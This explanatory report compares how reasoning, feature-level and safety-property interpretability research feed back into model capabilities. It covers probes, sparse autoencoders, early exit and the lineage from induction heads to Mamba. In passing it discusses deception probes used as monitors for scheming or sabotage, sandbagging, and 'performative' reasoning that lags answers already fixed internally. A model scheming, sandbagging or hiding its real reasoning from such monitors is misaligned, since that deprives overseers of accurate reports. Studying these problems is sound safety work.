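# Capability spillover from interpretability research: reasoning models, sparse autoencoder features and safety probes compared

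## What are the three kinds of interpretability research, and what counts as capability spillover?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned and how it computes its outputs. Developers design the procedure that trains a language model, but the procedure sets the values of the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody can tell why the model gave a particular answer just by reading those numbers. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from AI safety. A researcher who can look inside a model may notice that it is pursuing an objective its outputs conceal, or that it represents a claim in its own output as false. The same knowledge has commercial uses. If a model's internal state shows that its answer is already fixed halfway through a long calculation, a developer can stop the calculation there and pay for half as much computing.

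Capability spillover occurs when research done to understand models or make them safer also makes them more capable, or lowers the cost of what they can do. Its size depends on the kind of research and on how well a developer could have done without looking inside the model.

### Activations, probes, features and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for it, called an activation or hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the activation at any depth is a running sum of the earlier layers' contributions. This sum is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the channel through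 which the parts of the model exchange information. For example, the word "bank" starts with the same vector in every sentence, but some layers later its activation is different in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one piece of information. The simplest version takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation h and converts it to a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where the weights w and the offset b are learned from labelled examples and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A researcher might record a model's activations on a thousand true and a thousand false statements, fit w and b to tell the two sets apart, and use the probe to flag false statements in new text. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open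 Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations and need carefully chosen data. For example, if the false statements in the training set are also longer, the probe may be measuring length rather than falsehood.

A probe needs a question that somebody thought of in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list what an activation contains without one. Reading the numbers one at a time does not work, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, provided that only a few of them are active at once. An SAE tries to undo this packing. Its encoder E turns the activation h into a much longer vector z, a sparsity constraint keeps nearly all entries of z at zero, and its decoder D rebuilds the activation from the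 few that remain:

z = E(h), ĥ = D(z), trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily that sum is penalized. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the decoder stores a direction for each feature, so the SAE approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The Qwen Team (2026) released SAEs for seven Qwen models in *Qwen-Scope*. For Qwen3-8B, the SAEs rewrite an activation of 4,096 numbers in terms of roughly 65,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token. One feature in a Qwen3 model is active when the model drifts into Chinese.

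An SAE's reconstructions lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers put the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature SAE back into GPT-4, its predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute. An SAE is therefore an incomplete account of the model, though it can still be useful for picking out particular features.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a direction d, scaled by a strength α, to the activation:

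h' = h + αd

A positive α strengthens whatever d represents, and a negative α suppresses it. The direction may come from an SAE's decoder, a probe's weights, or the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, such as requests a model refuses and requests it accepts. After a model replied partly in Chinese to an English prompt, the Qwen Team suppressed the Chinese-language feature and got a reply in English on the same prompt. Steering can also test a probe. Barez and colleagues note that if pushing activations along the probe's direction changes the behaviour, this is evidence that the direction has a causal role and is not just correlated with the behaviour.

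### How a reasoning model learns

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before answering. It starts as an ordinary language model that has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text, and developers then train it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model example responses and adjust its weights to make each next token in the examples more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

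*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such pipeline in detail. The company first fine-tuned on thousands of worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then had the model write many candidate responses, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned again on these and non-reasoning material, about 800,000 samples in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The initial fine-tuning is not strictly necessary, since DeepSeek-AI also trained a version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, though its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages.

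The reinforcement learning step used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes as the dominant method for training with checkable rewards. For each question the model samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts; DeepSeek-AI used 16. A program scores each one, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compares each rollout with its own group:

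advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong rollouts less probable, and it limits how far a single step can move the model. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization train a second network to estimate how good a response is. Comparing rollouts within the group makes that network unnecessary.

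When all 16 rollouts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all 16 are right. This wastes considerable computing, since a single rollout in DeepSeek-AI's first stage could run to 32,768 tokens. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) aims to reduce that waste. Anything that shortens rollouts, or makes those in a group differ in informative ways, is therefore worth money to a developer.

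### Three lines of research and a rule for mixed cases

Reasoning interpretability studies how models that write long chains of thought reach their answers. A typical question is how early in the chain the activations determine the final answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) collects this work and separates its uses during training from its uses at inference, when the finished model runs.

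Feature-level interpretability splits activations into many separate features, mostly with SAEs, regardless of what those features represent. Researchers typically use it to find which features make up a given activation and what kinds of text activate each one. They usually work out what a feature represents afterwards, by collecting the passages that activate it most and having a language model summarise what those passages share.

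Safety-property interpretability is the search inside a model for one property that matters for safety, such as deception, a hidden objective or a false claim. For example, a researcher might test whether activations differ between honest and deliberately false answers. Probes are the natural tool because the researcher chooses the property before looking for it in the model. Sharkey and colleagues describe this approach more generally as finding components for given roles, in contrast to finding roles for a network's components.

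Studies in one line of research often use tools from another, so this report classifies each study by the object it analyses. A probe that estimates, at each step of a chain of thought, whether the model's current answer is right belongs to reasoning interpretability, although probes are the standard tool of safety work. An SAE used as a general coordinate system for sorting training examples counts as feature-level, even when the examples are mathematics problems and the result is a higher mathematics score. The Qwen Team's use of SAE features to plan safety training data is feature-level for the same reason.

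Surveys sometimes sort the field by its results instead. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), for instance, groups applications under alignment, capability and efficiency. That helps a developer find a tool, but it does not show which kind of research the tool came from. Sorting by task would be worse, because it would credit nearly every gain on a mathematics benchmark to reasoning interpretability.

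### What counts as spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) described an earlier version of this idea in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They noted that a method that improves a model on a safety metric may also raise its general capabilities. They called the additional capability a "capabilities externality" and advised researchers to measure every method separately on its safety goal and on some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition benchmark. *Safetywashing* (2024) similarly argued that safety evaluations should report how closely their scores track capabilities.

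Capability spillover is broader than this in one respect, because it doesn't have to involve a safety metric. A study meant only to explain how a model adds two numbers can still produce spillover. Spillover also includes savings, because a developer who spends a quarter less on each answer can use the money for longer reasoning or a larger model. The worksheet on safety and capabilities in *Representation Engineering* (2023) likewise lists efficiency as a general capability, alongside reasoning and planning.

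Calling an effect "capability spillover" does not imply that it is good or bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves held that more capable models can be safer or more dangerous. Whether researchers should publish work that spills over is a separate dispute.

### Gross gain and increment

A method that looks inside a model can bring a large improvement and still add little, if a cruder method would have done nearly as well. Two quantities keep these apart:

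gross gain = result with the method − result when nothing is done about the problem

increment = result with the method − result with the best black-box substitute at equal cost

A black-box substitute has the same aim but uses only the model's outputs, not its activations. These outputs are usually text, but some substitutes also use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Because those probabilities carry more information, a comparison has to state whether it allows them. A penalty that depends only on the written text still counts as black-box, even though ordinary fine-tuning sends corrections through the whole network.

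In an invented example, a reasoning model uses an average of 10,000 tokens per question. A probe detects when the answer is settled and triggers an early exit, stopping the chain of thought before the model would have ended it. This lowers the average to 7,600 tokens, a 24% reduction. A static budget, which sets the same limit on reasoning tokens for every question, lowers the average to 8,000, a 20% reduction. If accuracy is the same in both cases, the probe's gross gain is 24% and its increment over the static budget is 4 percentage points.

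The accuracy condition can change the result substantially. Suppose the static budget reaches 8,000 tokens only by cutting off hard questions, which lowers accuracy by two points. A developer who won't accept that loss has to loosen the limit until accuracy recovers, perhaps at 9,000 tokens. The budget then saves only 10%, and the probe's increment rises to 14 points. Ignoring accuracy can also overstate the probe's increment, because a probe that stops too early can show an arbitrarily large saving while producing wrong answers.

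The compute a method uses matters in a similar way. If running the probe takes as much compute as 3% of the original tokens, its net saving is 21%, only 1 point more than the static budget saves. SAEs can take even more compute, because the dictionary for a layer typically has more parameters than the layer itself, though a company that answers millions of questions a day can spread the training compute across all of them. Black-box methods can also use a lot of compute. Sampling several answers and stopping when they agree needs no activations, but it multiplies the tokens.

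The increment follows a standard that Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose for the whole field in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They would judge interpretability by the "marginal leverage gained over simpler methods", such as prompting or a small amount of fine-tuning, and complain that researchers too often compare interpretability methods only with one another. The increment can be negative, as on a benchmark they cite where prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. Nanda (2025), writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, similarly advises trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only once they have failed. But his simple methods include probing and steering, and the increment depends on whether a method uses access to the model's internals, not on whether it is simple. A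 linear probe that beats every output-only method therefore has a real increment, however simple it is.

### Where a result can enter a model's development

Interpretability has probably influenced models most often by giving people ideas. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, judged that it had so far had little effect on capabilities, but listed exceptions, including new architectures inspired by induction heads, a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. When someone reads a finding and builds a new design based on it, the gain is real, but it is hard to say how much of it to attribute to the finding.

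Other results need no such step. A training pipeline directly consumes a result when the result enters training as a choice of data, a loss term, a reward or a generated sample, without a person first turning it into a new idea. People still decide to build the pipeline, but once it runs, the output of the interpretability method changes the weights. It can do so at four points:

- Choice of data: the method decides which examples the model trains on, or which new ones to write. *From Insight to Action* (2026) selects training data by means of SAE features, where earlier selection methods treated the model as a black box.
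- Loss term: the loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and developers can add to it a quantity computed from activations. The Qwen Team penalised the Chinese-language features during fine-tuning on text in other languages.
- Reward: a signal from inside the model helps to score rollouts in reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* mentions work that uses the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, to shape the reward.
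- Generated rollout: steering produces a response that the model would rarely write unaided, and this response joins the group that GRPO or a similar algorithm compares. The Qwen Team steered a model into endless repetition so that training would have bad examples to push against.

A developer can also apply a rule after training, such as the early exit in the invented example or the suppression of a feature while the model runs. The weights don't change, so training hasn't used any interpretability result. The rule can still reduce the compute needed to run the model, which counts as capability spillover under the definition. It can also shape the training data later, if a developer collects the shortened chains of thought and fine-tunes the model on them.

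## Why was reasoning interpretability expected to help capabilities most?

The case that reasoning interpretability would help capabilities most builds on arguments that AI safety researchers first made about interpretability in general. In 2023, they were debating whether to publish interpretability research at all.

### The dispute over publishing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, supported interpretability research and guessed in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that it was not yet close to insights that would matter for capabilities. But he expected the field to come across serious capability improvements before it became good enough to make AI safe. By the time those improvements appeared, he thought, researchers would have to keep their findings within a network of people committed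 to not using them to advance frontier capabilities.

Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain of Convergence Analysis gave the underlying reason in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023): the better people understand a model, the more easily they can improve it. Their first example, DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how large a model should be for a given training budget, is weak because DeepMind drew its conclusions from the losses of many training runs, without looking inside the models. Their better example is a quote from Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who reported that Anthropic's work on "induction heads" was a core motivation for two recent capability papers, and that the papers' authors had confirmed this.

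The opposing view, that interpretability had hardly affected capabilities, came up in the comments on *Request* (2023), a post in which Soares asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. One commenter argued that a successful interpretability tool is also a debugging tool, which would speed up capability work. Another asked for a single example of a major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and put the field's capability externalities at "pretty much zero". The second commenter wanted to settle the matter by measuring capability and safety separately, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended in 2022.

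Others thought secrecy would be worse than some spillover. A commenter on Soares's earlier post pointed out that interpretability depends partly on software, which improves when thousands of people use it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

Separate measurement works for a method that someone applies to a model. It can't detect the effect of a finding that doesn't immediately change any model, because any effect comes later, when somebody else builds on the finding. A commenter answered the challenge with an example of this kind, the Hyena architecture, which was derived from an earlier one called Hungry Hungry Hippos.

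### Hungry Hungry Hippos

In a transformer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again. A head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each token's activation, so the activation at "Curie" records that "Marie" came before it. At the second "Marie", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses this record to locate "Curie" and makes it more probable as the next word. The induction head works on any repeated sequence, even one of random tokens.

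The Anthropic team proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict tokens better when more text precedes them. They followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, at the same point that in-context learning suddenly improved. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

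Nine months later Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to improve a rival to the transformer. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) instead carries a running state x, which it updates at each input u to produce an output y:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i,  y_i = C x_i + D u_i

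Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The compute required grows almost in proportion to sequence length, but SSMs predicted text less well than transformers. To find out why, the team tested small models on two artificial tasks. It chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and has to answer "2" when "a" appears again.

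The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
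| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to have both:

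output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The shift SSM stores the most recent tokens, so when the model reads "2" it can check whether the previous token was "a". If it was, the inner multiplication passes "2" to the diagonal SSM, which can hold it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q outputs the "2". This does roughly what a pair of attention heads does in induction, but without attention.

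On its own, H3 beat the better of the older SSMs by 3 points of perplexity. With two attention layers added to each, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, and the team scaled this hybrid form up to 2.7 billion parameters. The artificial tasks were also an imperfect guide to performance on real text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but had better perplexity. Not all the ideas came from interpretability. Fu and colleagues also credit linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less compute, and the recall task dates from 2016.

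*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about the H3 architecture, presented it as proof that interpretability can lead to capability advances, but called this type of architecture unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan replied that researchers had credited interpretability for advances before, but as far as he knew, none had lasted as models grew. He argued that each case is weak evidence because so few advances last, but that a lasting one could have a very large effect.

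Later designs replaced H3, but architectures derived from it are still in use. *Mamba* (2023) describes H3 as the basis of the best-known SSM architectures, and its own block merges a simplified H3 block with another standard component. Mamba's main innovation was to make the state update depend on the current token, so that the model can remember selectively. The paper motivates this change with two example tasks, one of which is induction. Dao, a lead author of H3, later co-wrote the Mamba-2 paper. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents models built largely from Mamba-2 layers with only a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) keeps it.

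Some of the original idea remains in this family. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that small Mamba models solve recall tasks by a form of induction that uses a short convolution (a filter over the last few tokens) to carry forward information about the key. H3's shift SSM was the same kind of filter. Induction heads have also inspired a change to attention itself. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proves that one modified attention layer can do what the standard construction does in two layers.

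### What an idea is worth

Hungry Hungry Hippos is a case of indirect spillover, in which someone gets an idea from a finding and builds something with it. The induction-head work mainly gave Fu and colleagues a reason to take two small tests seriously, and they used the results to decide what to build. The induction-head hypothesis could be useful in this way without being proved for large models.

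More than three and a half years passed between Anthropic's induction-head paper and Nemotron 3, so the lack of visible effects in 2023 was poor evidence that there would be none. Nobody can calculate how much the paper added to capabilities, because we don't know what Mamba would have looked like without it, and the later gains also depended on new algorithms and a great deal of engineering.

The study of induction heads supports the general claim that understanding networks helps people improve them. But it belongs to none of the three lines of research, so ranking them requires a separate argument.

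### The argument about reasoning

That argument begins with how much computation reasoning takes. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* describes 8,000 tokens of input and 16,000 of output as a common reasoning workload. An attention layer stores more data with each token the model writes, whereas a Mamba-2 layer keeps a state of constant size, and NVIDIA replaced most of its attention layers to generate long outputs more efficiently. Reinforcement learning multiplies the computation because the model answers each training question many times. At DeepSeek-AI's settings, the answers to a single question could use more than 500,000 tokens.

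Some of these tokens do nothing for the answer. Reasoning models often continue after they have settled on one, checking it again or trying another route to the same result. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in a companion to Nanda's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a way to measure this. Researchers keep the first k tokens of a chain of thought, let the model finish it many times, and estimate

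P(correct answer | first k tokens)

If this probability reaches 95% after 6,000 tokens of a 10,000-token chain and stays there, the last 4,000 tokens did not improve the model's chance of being right, and stopping at 6,000 would have saved 40% of the tokens. Resampling takes far too much compute to run on every answer, but if the activations also show when the probability has levelled off, a probe might detect it with little compute.

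Developers can use a finding of this kind almost immediately, whereas Fu and colleagues had to invent a new layer before the work on induction heads improved anything. A developer who can tell when a model has settled on an answer can stop it there and use the saved compute for extra attempts at each problem. NVIDIA raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of AI agents, from 62.7% to 71.9% by running agents in parallel and having the model verify its own work.

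Developers are also training models hardest on reasoning. NVIDIA trained the same model by reinforcement learning on competitive programming, financial research and other tasks, then trained specialist models and merged their skills into it. A pipeline like this already produces and scores large numbers of rollouts, so developers could use a signal about reasoning at many points in it. Such a signal may also address much of what the training adds. A comparison of models before and after reasoning training, supervised by the Google DeepMind team, found the differences concentrated in a few habits such as backtracking. Before the training, the models could already backtrack when prompted, but were poor at judging when to do it.

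The property that a safety probe detects is usually not a general skill. The Google DeepMind team, for example, wants deception probes as monitors that use little compute and flag scheming or sabotage while a model runs. A flag may prevent harm, but it doesn't help the model solve a harder equation or solve the same one in fewer tokens. However, a model that makes fewer false claims is a better product. The team also hopes that methods using a model's internals will detect or prevent sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If they do, developers would get more useful work from the model.

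Feature-level work falls between these two. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain features for mathematical methods as well as for flattery, so the capability gain depends on which features a developer uses.

Parts of this ranking appeared in the 2023 debate. McKernon and Shovelain thought it much safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because knowledge of its plans can be used to improve its planning. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also favoured research on values, and expected a solution to superposition, the problem that SAEs address, to do more harm than good unless advanced AI was close. These views rank something like safety-property work lower for capability benefit than the other two lines, but they don't compare reasoning with features, and they predate models such as DeepSeek-R1. Ranking reasoning interpretability first is an inference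 from the arguments about cost and training effort.

Those arguments concern how valuable the findings would be, not how easy they would be to obtain or use. The Google DeepMind team calls the interpretability of reasoning models "extremely neglected", partly because most methods study a single pass through the network, while a chain of thought consists of thousands of passes with a random choice of token after each. The team also warns that using a model's internals in training would require substantial changes to standard infrastructure, and that any such method has to compete with getting better data.

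The expectation therefore assumes that findings about reasoning are used in training, and not only in rules for stopping a finished model early. It also assumes that simpler methods, such as a static budget or a penalty on long answers, don't work as well.

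## How do findings about reasoning models shorten their reasoning?

Researchers have used findings about reasoning models to shorten chains of thought in two ways. One is early exit, in which a probe ends the reasoning once the answer looks settled, and the other is steering. Both methods are applied after training, so they lower the model's running costs but don't use the findings directly in training.

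### Early exit with a probe

A reasoning model often writes several candidate answers on the way to its final one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether the activations reveal that a candidate answer is correct. Their method, an early example of its kind, has six steps:

1. Run the model on problems with known answers and save its chains of thought.
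2. Cut each chain into chunks, starting a new chunk wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signals a new attempt. A second language model extracts the candidate answer from each chunk and labels it right or wrong.
3. Record the last layer's activation at the final token of each chunk.
4. Train a probe on these activations to estimate the probability that the chunk's answer is correct.
5. Choose a threshold for that probability, such as 0.85.
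6. On a new problem, apply the probe at each candidate answer. The first time its estimate exceeds the threshold, end the reasoning and return that answer.

The threshold is only useful if the probe is calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct. On problems like those in the training set, most probes gave scores that differed from the actual share of correct answers by less than 0.1 on average. The probes could also be simple, and the search over probe designs often selected a linear one.

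The early-exit test used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model got 88.6% of the problems right when allowed to finish its reasoning. A threshold of 0.85 cut tokens by about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, while a threshold of 0.9 cut them by 19% with no loss of accuracy. These savings are relative to letting the model finish, but the probe also beat a rule that stopped after a fixed number of candidate answers.

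### How early the answer is fixed

This probe can act only after the model has written an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the answer before it appears in the text. They ran two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions with four options. One set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in the chain of thought, the team compared three ways to predict which option the model would finally choose:

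- A probe reads the activations up to that point.
- Forced answering cuts the chain there, closes the reasoning and has the model give a letter at once.
- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the chain so far and names the option the model seems to be heading for, or declines to name one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice well from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. The team calls this reasoning "performative" because the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already contain. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. The team measured this difference by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435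 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning was performative even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

Linear probes failed at this task. The best one predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice on MMLU with 31.9% accuracy, little better than guessing. Such a probe reads the activation of a single token, and most tokens in a long chain don't carry the answer. The information appears at particular tokens, and where they fall differs from chain to chain. The team therefore used attention probes, which learn where to look. In the simplest form, the probe gives every token so far a weight and classifies the weighted average:

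a_t = softmax_t(q·h_t), prediction = softmax(W Σ_t a_t h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, q is a learned vector that determines the weights, and W is learned too and produces the answer. The attention probe reached 88.0%. An identical probe trained on randomly shuffled labels stayed near chance, which is evidence that the attention probe was reading the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions itself. Zhang and colleagues' linear probes probably succeeded because their task was easier, since it only involved judging an answer from the activation right where the model had finished it.

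Reasoning can be shortened most on recall questions, because the model can often answer them before it has reasoned at all. DeepSeek-R1 went through the four options three times when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, although the probe assigned more than 90% probability to one of them throughout. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and stayed there. On some other questions, the chain of thought changed the result. In one about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one that holds for Python 2, but it changed when the model identified the question as being about Python 3. Reasoning also helped smaller models more on the same questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

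The paper's headline figures are token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy". In its detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% on MMLU and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond, both with 97% of the original performance. The headline figure is higher than the detailed one on MMLU but lower on GPQA-Diamond, so the two sets cannot use the same accuracy standard. The detailed figures are safer to use because they come with a stated performance loss. The method returns the probe's own prediction as the answer, which works for multiple-choice questions with four options but not when the user needs a worked solution or code.

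### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, extended the idea to open-ended answers. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence p_i in it after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence most:

i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

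In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, confidence tends to jump in one sentence instead of climbing steadily. The largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 often crossed the boundary after only 13–23% of its tokens, compared with 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

To check that the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it, the team altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later text still has some effect on the answer.

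Scalena and colleagues conclude that where the boundary falls depends more on the model family than on the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain for questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues saw the most performative reasoning on those questions.

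Finding the boundary this way requires forcing an answer after every sentence, which takes too much computation for everyday use. So the team trained an attention probe, using only MATH-500 chains, to classify each sentence into one of three stages: no answer yet, a temporary answer, or the final answer. A program ends the reasoning once the probe has classified k sentences in a row as final. On other MATH-500 chains from gpt-oss-20b, k = 1 saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of full accuracy, while k = 5 saved 26% and kept 98%. Full accuracy was 80%, so it fell by about nine points at k = 1 and less than two at k = 5. Few developers would accept a nine-point loss, so 26% is the more realistic figure.

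The same probe also saved tokens on other tasks: 25% on AIME 2025, 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 6% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Accuracy fell most on ZebraLogic, from 97% to 86%. On tasks it was not trained on, the probe fired before the boundary in up to 20% of gpt-oss-20b's chains. It still did better on every task than cutting each chain at the same percentage of its length.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, measured how much reasoning could be cut. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded when the answer last changed. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. On harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, 32–67% of reasoning tokens came after that point. Using a linear probe to decide when to stop saved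 about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by about 2%. Part of the gap between 760 and 500 is unavoidable, because nobody can know when the answer changes whether it will change again. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer often changed for a few sentences and then changed back.

### Checking without extra queries

Generating fewer tokens doesn't always save time. Some early-exit methods pause the model and make it write a trial answer, and each trial takes extra computation. *SpecExit* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) timed one such method, DEER, on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. DEER shortened responses by 32% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and by 44% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but the runs took 48% and 28% longer, respectively, than without it.

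SpecExit avoids the trials by building on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The draft model works from hidden states, and Yang and colleagues widened its output layer so that the same pass also estimates how confident the model is, how far the reasoning has progressed, and how many tokens remain. To make training labels, they tried closing the reasoning after each paragraph and kept the earliest point at which the model still gave its original answer. At run time, a program smooths the estimates over successive steps and checks them at paragraph breaks. If they pass their thresholds, it replaces the next token with the marker that ends the reasoning. This requires training the draft model but leaves the large model unchanged.

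Compared with speculative decoding alone, SpecExit cut the length of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's responses on GSM8K by 66% and made the run 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy was 75.3% with SpecExit and 79.3% without it. Some of that difference may be noise, because speculative decoding should leave a model's accuracy unchanged, but here it scored three points above the plain model. With Qwen3-4B-Thinking on GSM8K, SpecExit shortened responses by 54%, and accuracy fell by one point. On AIME problems, it shortened the same model's responses by only 10%, and the run took slightly longer than with speculative decoding alone.

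### Steering

For steering, researchers usually obtain the direction by subtracting averages. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, collected chains of thought on 500 tasks from small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o then labelled the passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty or tested an example. For each behaviour, the direction is

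d = mean activation where the behaviour occurs − mean activation over all responses

The team included the token just before each labelled passage because the model switches to the new behaviour there. They took the direction from the layer where adding it would change the next-token predictions most. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the models abandon an approach more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

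Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, extracted a direction for reasoning length. They recorded activations at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model had written any of it, and subtracted the average for the easiest MATH questions from the average for harder ones. Four levels of difficulty gave four almost parallel directions, and the difference grew as the questions got harder. A linear probe on the same activations predicted how many reasoning tokens would follow, with a correlation above 0.8 for several models.

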